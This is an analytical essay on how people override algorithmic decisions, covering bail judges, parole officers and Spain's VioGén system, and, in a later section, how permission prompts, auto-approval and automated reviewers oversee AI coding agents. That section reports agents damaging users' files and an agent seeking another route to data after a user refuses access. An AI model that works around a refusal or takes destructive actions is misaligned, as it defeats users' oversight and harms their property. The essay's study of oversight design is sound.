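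| Change | If she fears blame | If she wants to look skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can't see the recommendation | More overrides in both directions | Fewer overrides in both directions |
| Newspapers report more crimes by released defendants | More harsh overrides, fewer lenient ones | Little change |
| Her evaluator already knows how good she is | Little change | Fewer overrides in both directions |

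Almog's Upwork experiment is close to the test in the first row, and its result fits the idea that workers wanted to look skilled. But mistaking a cat for a dog is no worse than the reverse, so workers who feared blame had little reason to favor either answer. Almog also tried something like the test in the last row by assuring the HR specialist that all the workers had good records and telling some workers about this assurance. This made no measurable difference, perhaps because a general assurance reveals little about any one person's judgment.

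The two motives may also have different audiences. Voters may hear about a judge only when a release goes badly wrong, while the senior colleagues who decide on her promotion can read her reasons for disagreeing with a tool. She could become more cautious before an election and more willing to disagree with the tool when a higher court has a vacancy. Comparing how often she overrides each kind of recommendation at those two times would help show which audience she had in mind.

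## Whether overrides make decisions more accurate

People can override a tool for a bad reason and still be right. A judge may detain a man because she fears bad press, and he may in fact be dangerous. Overrides that nearly all go one way can also be right, if they correct for something the tool leaves out. Researchers therefore have to look at what happened afterwards to find out whether overrides help.

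The results are mixed, but most reflect poorly on the people who make the final decision. In one large American city, about nine in ten bail judges did worse than the tool would have done if it had released the same number of people. In Georgia, police arrested parolees less often when parole officers supervised them more closely than the tool recommended, but this may be because closer supervision reduces arrests, not because the officers predicted well. In a Wisconsin trial, seeing the tool's advice did little to improve a judge's accuracy, and the tool would have been too severe on its own.

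### The missing outcomes

Federal probation officers' overrides made risk levels worse at predicting rearrest. Researchers could check this because everyone the officers rated was living in the community. Overrides in bail decisions are harder to check because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved. Similarly, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

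When a judge detains people whom the tool would have released, comparing her with the tool requires knowing how many of them would have missed court or committed a new crime, which researchers call misconduct. This can't be observed, so the result depends heavily on what one assumes. Angelova and colleagues found that up to 98% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied did worse than the tool if no detained defendant would have committed misconduct, but that none did worse if every one would have.

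Using the records of released defendants with the same scores is also unreliable. If judges detain the low scorers who have threatened a witness, the low scorers they release will be safer than low scorers in general, and the tool will look better than it is.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases only the safest defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a version of the tool set to release the same share of defendants.

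In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 700 have low scores and a 10% chance of misconduct, 200 have medium scores and a 20% chance, and 100 have high scores and a 40% chance. The tool recommends detaining only the high scorers. If judges always followed it, 110 of the 900 people released (12.2%) would commit misconduct.

| Who decides | Low scorers released | Medium scorers released | High scorers released | Misconduct among those released |
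|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool, original cut-off | 700 | 200 | 0 | 12.2% |
| A strict judge who agrees with the tool's ranking | 700 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| The tool, stricter cut-off | 700 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| A judge who ranks people differently | 560 | 100 | 40 | 13.1% |

When the tool's cut-off is set to match the strict judge's, the two release the same people and get the same result, so her apparent advantage in accuracy comes from her stricter threshold. The last judge releases 700 people, the same number as the tool, so her extra 3.1 points must come from releasing riskier people. With good private information, she could have got the rate below 10% by detaining low scorers she knew to be dangerous and releasing safer people in their place.

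In symbols, the effect of judge $j$'s discretion is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people she releases, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate the tool would get with its cut-off set to release the same share. A positive number means that her discretion made decisions worse.

The court's records give $M_j$ directly. To get $M_{s(j)}$, the researchers need the average risk of everyone below a given score, including the people whom judges detained. They can estimate this because of how the court assigns cases. About 60 judges rotate through shifts day and night, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people who arrive at the same time. After an adjustment for shifts, different judges' defendants should be about equally risky on average.

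If one judge released everybody below the cut-off, her records would show the whole group's misconduct rate. When no judge does, the researchers plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this at other cut-offs gives the tool's expected misconduct rate for every release rate found among the judges.

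### What the overrides did to misconduct

At the judges' existing release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the others. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

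People released by strict judges misbehaved about as often as those released by lenient ones. This suggests that judges were not detaining the riskiest people, because if they had been, the judges who released the fewest people should have seen the least misconduct among them.

Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% for all defendants, so the detained defendants must have been safer on average than those released. Since 83% of defendants were released, these rates imply that only about 9% of the detained would have misbehaved. A similar calculation for harsh overrides alone gives about 10%, compared with about 14% for defendants whom judges released as the tool recommended.

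These implied figures are sensitive to small errors. Because judges detained only a sixth of defendants, an error of one percentage point in the estimate for everyone changes the estimate for the detained by about six points. When the researchers used a more flexible curve instead of a straight line, the estimate for everyone fell from 14.7% to 13.5%, which would put misconduct among the detained at an implausibly low 2%. The safer conclusion is that judges mostly failed to pick out the riskier defendants, rather than that they tended to jail the lower-risk ones.

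Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieved. But it would also have meant about 1,950 more releases a year and, if 9% of those people misbehaved, about 170 more cases of misconduct. One could well think the extra releases worth the extra misconduct, but that is a judgement about a trade-off. The 300 avoidable offences are a cleaner measure of the judges' mistakes, because they come from comparing the judges with a tool that releases equally many people.

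The 90% is also an estimate that corrects for noise in each judge's results. Before that correction, the share of judges who look worse than the tool is substantially lower. The correction assumes that the judges' true effects follow a bell curve, but an alternative correction gave 92%. When the researchers extended the straight line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that point, the share was still at least 87%, so the result seems to depend less on the line than one might fear.

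The differences between judges largely persisted over time, so luck does not explain them. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who were predicted from their earlier cases to be one point worse than the tool were, on average, 0.69 points worse in their later cases.

### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill". They counted judges as high-skill if the probability that they did worse than the tool was below 90%, so the group could include judges who were probably worse than the tool. As a group, though, the high-skill judges cut misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the tool, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

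The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so deferring more does not explain their skill. Experience, politics and legal training made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but with so many traits compared among 62 judges, one such result could easily be chance.

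The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts that the tool used, to find out where the groups differed. The two models performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The better judges therefore seem to have been using information that the tool didn't use, while the weaker ones seem to have been adding noise.

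The risk reports suggest that low-skill and high-skill judges differed partly in how they weighed facts about the defendant. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight to aggravating factors and to charges of violence against adults, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill ones put more weight on race and less on mental health, drug problems and what defendants could afford to pay.

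Low-skill and high-skill judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case revealed little about the next defendants. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups is borderline statistically significant, but the fall for all judges combined is clear.

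This fall came mainly from harsh overrides of recommendations to release, and it had faded by the fourth shift. It was concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points, compared with 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, but that estimate, with a standard error of 2.5 points, is too imprecise to show whether the additional defendants detained were especially dangerous. If judges had detained another 5% of defendants, and two in five of those would have misbehaved if released, the misconduct rate would have dropped by only about 1.5 points, too little for this test to detect.

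### What the judges were trying to do

The method assumes that judges want to release people in order of their risk of misconduct. The law in this city requires them to, but they may have had other goals. For example, a judge who cared mostly about violence would score poorly if she ignored the risk of missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool.

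Aims that vary from defendant to defendant are harder to rule out. Suppose a judge accepts a risk of up to 30% for defendants who look after small children, but only 15% for everyone else. A tool with a single cut-off could release as many people with less misconduct, even though she predicted everyone's risk correctly. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by comparing judges with the tool separately by defendants' race, age, education and severity of charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. Those checks would miss a preference for parents. They could fairly reply that such a judge is still failing at the task the law gave her. At sentencing, judges may lawfully weigh other aims, so neither that reply nor the method would work.

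Racial fairness does not seem to explain why the weaker judges were less accurate. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool in how often they released equally risky people, and the judges who were more accurate than the tool tended to have smaller gaps too.

A more serious problem is that judges set different conditions for release. High-skill judges were about 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If the supervision and treatment prevented some misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from better choices about whom to release.

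### Closer supervision in Georgia

This problem is much larger for parole, because every override changes how officers treat someone. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A tool scored each person from 1 to 10. The recommended level of supervision was standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised, the strictest level, for 9 or 10. Officers could choose a different level.

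The researchers focused on 8,352 people whose scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9 put them next to a cut-off. People on either side of a cut-off should be fairly similar, even though the tool recommends different levels for them.

| Recommended level | Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 1,771 | 54.5% |
| Standard | Raised | 371 | 51.8% |
| High | Followed | 2,979 | 63.3% |
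| High | Raised | 570 | 56.3% |
| High | Lowered | 943 | 62.4% |
| Specialised | Followed | 1,407 | 68.1% |
| Specialised | Lowered | 311 | 66.6% |

The paper's summary gives 1,254 harsh overrides and 941 lenient ones, but the breakdown above adds up to the reverse. The breakdown is probably right, because the averages in the summary fit only the breakdown's counts. At the high level, where officers could move people either way, 62% of the overrides were lenient. If the breakdown is right, Georgia's officers leaned the opposite way from federal probation officers, at least near the cut-offs.

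Assamidanov and Powell found that people with harsh overrides were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on which other facts they adjusted for. Lenient overrides made no significant difference. They conclude that harsh overrides reduce reoffending and that lenient ones save officers' time without reducing safety.

Neither result shows that the officers predicted better than the tool. If they had, and closer supervision had no effect, the people they moved up would have had more arrests than others with the same score. Fewer arrests could mean either that supervision worked or that the officers misjudged the risk. Suppose the tool's score implies a 60% chance of arrest. One officer moves up people whose true chance is 66%, and closer supervision lowers it to 55%. Another moves up people whose true chance was already 55%, and supervision has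 no effect. Both groups end up with the same arrest rate, although only the first officer correctly identified people at higher risk than their score implied.

Assamidanov and Powell favour the first explanation. They argue that officers raise the supervision level of people they think are riskier, so supervision must have prevented even more arrests than the figures suggest. Their own data make this doubtful. People with harsh overrides had more past arrests for violence and had served longer sentences than people whose level officers left unchanged, but they were also about a year older and had fewer past arrests for felonies and drugs. Officers may have been reacting to how serious a new crime would be, while raising the level of people who were less likely to be arrested for any crime.

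The main analysis compares parolees who received an override with parolees who did not, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. The state did assign officers to parolees at random, so one could instead compare the whole caseloads of officers who often raise supervision levels with those of officers who rarely do. These caseloads would start out alike, so a difference in arrests would help show what the extra supervision achieved. Powell also worked for the department that employs the officers.

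Even if the supervision prevented arrests, it might have worked equally well on anyone. To show that the officers' judgement helped, the department would have to raise some people's supervision levels at random and check whether the people the officers chose benefited more.

### The Wisconsin trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared judicial decisions made with and without a pretrial tool's advice. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turned these scores into a recommendation. The judge received the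 scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same trial with a different method. Both papers use interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The next table shows how often the judge disagreed with the tool.

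| | Tool recommended a signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the tool | 89 of 599 (15%) | 195 of 344 (57%) |
| Judge saw the tool | 70 of 613 (11%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

When the judge saw the recommendations, 70% of the overrides were lenient, but so were 69% of the disagreements when the judge had not seen them. So the leniency came almost entirely from how the judge would have decided anyway. Seeing the recommendations reduced disagreement in both directions, raising overall agreement from 70% to 76%. The effects on severity cancelled out, so the judge set cash bail about as often with the tool (26% of cases) as without it (25%).

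#### The judge with and without the tool

Nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the missing-outcome problem arises here too. But because of randomisation, the two groups of arrestees should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If one group has more of these people released on signature bonds, it has correspondingly fewer given cash bail needlessly. Comparing safe releases therefore shows how much needless bail differs between the groups, even though its level in each is unknown.

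For new crimes, the published counts allow a rough estimate of total errors. Without the tool, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people, and 211 of those 705 committed a new crime. With the tool, the judge gave them to 705 of 948 people, and 202 of those 705 committed a new crime. Mistaken releases fell from 22.4% of all cases to 21.3%. Safe releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. Total errors fell by 1.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

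Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the arrestees and found no significant change in accuracy for any of the three outcomes. They also found no sign that the judge was more likely to override mistaken recommendations than correct ones. Imai and colleagues saw hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but little effect overall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review likewise concludes that such tools have had modest effects at most.

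#### The tool alone

The tool alone decided none of the trial's cases, so its results have to be inferred from the judge's decisions. The outcome is known where the judge gave a signature bond and the tool would have set cash bail, but it is missing where the judge set cash bail and the tool would have given a signature bond. There were few cases with missing outcomes because the judge was usually more lenient than the tool, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate a fairly narrow range for how the tool would have done.

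The tool would have set cash bail needlessly more often than the judge, especially for non-white arrestees, but the two generally did not differ significantly in mistaken releases. Whether this makes the tool worse depends on how bad each error is considered. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. At the lower weights tested, neither was clearly better. Imai and colleagues had likewise concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

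This result doesn't necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic one, where the tool beat most judges, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues moved the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested whether the tool or the judge was better at ranking people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues left the cut-off where the county had set it, and at that setting the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes because its cut-off is too strict.

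The results for violent crime show how much the cut-off matters. Only about 6% of the arrestees committed a new violent crime. If both kinds of error count equally, giving everyone a signature bond would be wrong in roughly 6% of cases, while the judge, who set cash bail in 25%, was wrong in at least 19%. By that standard, anyone who sets cash bail often will do badly, however well they predict. Testing whether the judge or the tool was better at predicting violent crime would require lowering the tool's share of cash bail to 25% and comparing them again.

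Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, to make the same decisions from the tool's inputs. It too set needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The same caution about cut-offs applies to this result.

Cash bail also doesn't always keep people in jail. Many people paid, and about a quarter of those given cash bail later missed court. The analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if that person paid and misbehaved anyway. Imai and colleagues handle this better by separating people whom bail would stop from misbehaving from those who would misbehave regardless, but this requires stronger assumptions.

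Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined when the judge should see the tool's advice. For new crimes, the best simple rule was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. This rule would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

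## How human vetoes over AI decisions are designed

The best rule in the Wisconsin trial specified only when a judge should see the tool's advice. An organisation also has to decide which way a person may change the result, what happens if they do nothing, how much work an override takes, how many overrides they may make and who reviews those overrides. Any of these choices can push overrides in one direction, even if the people making the overrides favour neither.

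Spanish police could raise a domestic-violence risk level but not lower it. General laws on human oversight require a person's involvement but tend not to specify which way that person may change a decision. People who use AI coding agents approve almost every permission request, and many turn the requests off.

### Permitted direction: Spain's VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police answer questions about the case. VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for tracking such cases, uses the answers to estimate the risk of another attack. The version in the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), a ministry manual for officers, has 35 indicators, including the use of weapons, an escalation of attacks or threats in the past six months, and whether the woman thinks the man could kill her.

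The resulting level determines how police protect the woman. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time. For women with the highest scores, they provide an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard the woman's house.

The manual allows officers to correct the automatic result upward ("al alza") when they have information that justifies it. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues write in a research poster about the system that an officer can increase the risk level but not reduce it. That was the procedure around 2020. A new protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), replaced it on 30 June 2025, so the rule may have changed.

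AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. If the one-way rule already applied then, that figure includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it, so it may overstate how much officers deferred to the software.

A rule that lets people raise a risk level but not lower it matters only if they would otherwise have lowered some. Such a rule would have blocked about 1% of American federal probation officers' overrides, but 61% of those in Guay and Parent's Canadian sample. The federal officers' rare downward overrides seemed more accurate than their upward ones, so the rule would have blocked some of their better overrides. It would also block an override based on Meehl's hip cast, which is a reason to lower an estimate.

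A one-way power also changes how strict the software should be. Let $d$ be the share of women whom the software puts at a high level, and $h$ the share of the others whom officers then raise to it. The final share is

$$d + h(1-d)$$

which is never below $d$. Suppose the police have enough staff to protect 20% of women at the high level, and officers raise 5% of the rest. If the software itself puts 20% there, the final share is 24%, and some women will get less protection than their level promises. To end at 20%, the software should put only about 15.8% there.

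The argument for letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it is that a missed warning can end in a killing, while an unneeded police check is mostly a nuisance. This is reasonable for a single case, but across many cases, unneeded checks take patrols away from other houses. The rule is easiest to defend if officers seldom raise a level without good cause.

Under the 2020 procedure, a level could still fall when police reassessed the case, but officers could not lower it on their own judgment. Police reassess each case with a second form, which has its own formula. If there has been no new incident, the form includes eight indicators of good behaviour by the man, such as keeping his distance, showing remorse or joining a help programme. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine each, so they would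 often reassess a level that was too high.

An officer who disagreed with a high score could also have lowered it by answering a doubtful question differently. One indicator is whether the man has shown "exaggerated" jealousy, which honest officers could judge differently. Some of Virginia's pretrial officers did something similar with defendants' employment. A ban on downward overrides may therefore lead some officers to lower scores through their answers instead, which would not be recorded as overrides.

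The same design can favour leniency, for example, if a health insurer lets software approve treatment but requires a doctor to sign every refusal.

### Whether silence approves or blocks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending emails. The agent may wait for the user's approval before each action, or it may proceed unless she interrupts. If she doesn't respond, the first design blocks the action and the second allows it. An attentive user could stop most of the same actions under either design, so the choice matters most when she is tired, distracted or away from her desk.

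Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to wait for approval by default, but many users changed that setting as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

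Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed, which may be partly true. But automatic approval also gives users more occasions to interrupt, because the agent no longer stops to ask about each action. Some interruptions had nothing to do with a bad decision. In 7%, the user already had enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they supplied such context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

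The power to interrupt is less useful when an action is quick or permanent. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and nobody can recall an email that has already reached a customer. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Anthropic's own model did the classifying. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

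#### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check reviews each action in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many were clicking by reflex.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people review actions carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if that share were harmless. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. Its better evidence is a test in which researchers planted a dangerous command and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

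Users may also intervene in a fair share of tasks even if they refuse few prompts. If a task produces 50 prompts and users have an independent 3% chance of refusing each one, they will refuse at least one in 78% of tasks. In practice, refusals probably cluster in a few troubled tasks, so the share of tasks with a refusal would be lower, but it could still be well above 3%.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, because a plan describes the whole job and appears far less often than a prompt. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different one, so many of the rejections may have been about style or preference. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore exaggerates how much better people are at spotting danger in a plan.

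It matters what an agent asks people to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several designs in current use. Some agents ask about every use of a tool. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished changes. OpenAI's Codex lets actions run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks only when an action would reach outside it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action as well as approve or reject it, so the user can replace the agent's decision instead of only vetoing it.

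Anthropic's new default also changes the direction of the override. With a permission prompt, the user can override the agent by stopping an action it has proposed. When the automated check blocks an action and the agent asks her for approval, she can override the check only by allowing the action. A company that counted overrides before and after the change might wrongly conclude that its staff had become reckless, because the overrides it counted would have gone from stopping actions to allowing them.

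Automated reviewers don't refuse much either. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have needed a user's approval, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of those 720.

#### Accidents and automatic approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

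The 80 accident reports involving automatic approval are 28% of the total. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. If users of other agents behave similarly, sessions without prompts account for only slightly more than their share of the accidents. People who switch off the prompts may also give their agents longer and riskier jobs. The reports show that automatic approval lets accidents happen, but they can't show how many accidents permission prompts would have prevented.

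A design that only makes people slow down would not solve the problem with the 31 uninformative prompts. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, so a user who reads every prompt carefully could still approve something harmful.

### Rules set in advance

Users who are tired of permission prompts could write rules that answer some of them in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

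People in one group approved or refused every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The next table gives the share of overreaching actions that each arrangement blocked, calculated from Yan's counts and the differences between the groups.

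| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user, each time | 60% |
| An AI model | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 40% |

The rules did worst, mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they then approved most of what they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

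If their rules for these actions were typical, participants in the third group saw about 200 prompts for overreaching actions and approved two-thirds of them. The people who decided every time approved only 40%. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the third group saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 against 18. Perhaps setting some rules made people feel the system was already protecting them. Yan's three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't test this.

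Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but an action arguably isn't overreach if the user is happy to approve it, perhaps because the agent thought of something she had forgotten. The participants also had no money or private messages of their own at stake, so some approvals may have been harmless generosity towards a simulated assistant. This weakens the claim that people failed to protect themselves, but it doesn't explain why those with rules approved more than those without, since both groups saw the same simulated day.

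The experiment suggests that most users will choose an "ask" option whenever a system offers one. A designer who wants rules to replace prompts might have to leave that option out for some kinds of action, and accept that people will sometimes regret the rule they chose.

### Effort

A system can also make one answer more work than the other. In the simple threshold model, a judge detains anyone whose risk $p$ exceeds $B/C$, the benefit of release divided by the harm of misconduct. Suppose that each override costs her some extra effort, $k$, such as writing out a reason. She now overrides a recommendation to release only if $pC - B > k$, and a recommendation to detain only if $B - pC > k$. Her thresholds become

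$$\frac{B+k}{C} \ \text{(release recommended)}, \qquad \frac{B-k}{C} \ \text{(detention recommended)}.$$

With a benefit of 1, a harm of 5 and an effort of 0.25, she would detain at a risk above 25% when the tool recommends release and above 15% when it recommends detention. Between 15% and 25%, she follows the tool's recommendation. Without the effort, her threshold would be 20% in both cases.

| Who has to give a reason | Threshold when the tool recommends release | Threshold when it recommends detention |
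|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 20% |
| Anyone who overrides | 25% | 15% |
| Only those who detain against advice | 25% | 20% |
| Only those who release against advice | 20% | 15% |

Requiring reasons for decisions in only one direction therefore makes decisions in the other direction more likely. For example, Kentucky's bail law never recommended detention, so only a harsher decision could require a reason.

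In the model, requiring effort to override removes the overrides that the judge thinks least valuable, which helps only if she knows which of her overrides are good. Federal probation officers had to justify every discretionary override in writing, and those overrides still made prediction slightly worse. The paperwork may not have deterred the officers much, because in nearly half of these cases they might have avoided it by filing the override under an official policy ground.

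With AI agents, approving usually takes less effort than vetoing. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, offer a "don't ask again" button, so one click can replace hundreds of later approvals. According to Anthropic's August announcement, 62% of users have either pressed it or used the mode that skips permission checks.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but if she objected to the aim, she may have to refuse several times. For example, if she won't let an agent open a file of salaries, it might then ask to search her email for the same figures, which wouldn't break any rule she has set. She would have to notice that the new request serves the same purpose as the old one.

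Deadlines also discourage developers from reading requests carefully, because the agent stops working while it waits for an answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A vendor that used past approvals to decide which actions no longer need approval could stop asking about actions that users approved only because they were tired.

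### Limits on the number of overrides

Virginia asks its pretrial officers to override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations. This kind of limit doesn't distinguish between stricter and more lenient overrides, but it can still change the balance between them.

Suppose a court limited overrides to 15% of cases for the mid-Atlantic bail judges, who made about 101 harsh and 86 lenient overrides per 1,000 cases. They would have to give up about 37 of those 187 overrides. The outcome would depend on which ones they gave up, and on whether the limit applied to all cases together or to each type of recommendation separately.

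| Limit | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides | Net change in people detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 86 | +15 |
| 15% of all cases, judges give up lenient overrides first | 101 | 49 | +52 |
| 15% of all cases, judges give up harsh overrides first | 64 | 86 | −22 |
| 15% of each recommendation | 101 | 24 | +77 |

Judges who fear blame would probably keep their harsh overrides and give up lenient ones, as in the second row. The limit would then add 37 detentions per 1,000 cases, even though it might have been meant to keep judges close to a fairly lenient tool.

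The rule in the last row looks the fairest and has the largest effect. Judges overrode only 12% of the recommendations to release, so a 15% limit would not affect those overrides. They overrode 54% of the much rarer recommendations to detain, and the limit would cut those overrides from 86 to 24. A uniform percentage limit therefore restricts overrides of whichever kind of recommendation people reject most often.

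A court could avoid the tilt by cutting both kinds of override by the same proportion. A limit of 150 would then allow about 81 harsh overrides and 69 lenient ones. But this treats the judges' existing pattern as correct, which makes little sense if the court introduced the limit because it distrusted their overrides. A better limit would be based on evidence about which overrides turn out badly, as in the Zalando pricing experiment.

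Any limit on overrides also gives staff a reason to leave them unrecorded, as some of Virginia's officers did. If an agency's override rate falls after it introduces a limit, it should check whether outcomes have changed too.

### A second reviewer

Whether requiring two people to agree works as a safeguard depends on which decision needs the second signature. Suppose a company has two people review an agent's actions. Each stops 60% of overreaching actions, like the people in Yan's experiment who decided every time, and 5% of actions the user needs. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

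| Rule | Overreaching actions stopped | Needed actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 5% |
| Both must approve an action | 84% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree to stop an action | 36% | 0.25% |

Adding a second reviewer makes the system more cautious if either person can block an action (second row), but less cautious if either can let it through (third row).

Assuming that the two reviewers are independent is also optimistic. If the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already approved, she may look less carefully, and the first may relax because someone else will check. The 84% is best treated as an upper limit unless the two review the case separately.

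Federal probation offices require a supervisor's approval only when an officer overrides the tool, so supervisors can stop a bad override but never see the cases where an officer should have overridden the tool and didn't. This rule makes the tool's result more likely to stand. Whether it also leads to harsher outcomes depends on which overrides supervisors reject. At ICE, supervisors increasingly overruled releases, so the second review pushed outcomes towards detention.

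The second reviewer can also be a program. After VioGén's first formula assigned a risk level, a second formula, the H scale, automatically examined only the cases rated as no apparent risk, low or medium. It checked for signs of lethal violence and could raise a woman's level to medium or high. Officers could also raise the level, but neither the H scale nor the officers could lower an initial assessment. The ministry based the H scale on a national review of domestic killings, and in its manual it advises caution about the results because such killings are hard to predict.

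### What the law asks

Laws on human oversight mostly concern whether a person took part in a decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance, and 10 concerned American criminal-justice risk tools and the Allegheny County screening tool. Green quotes several rules with rather different requirements.

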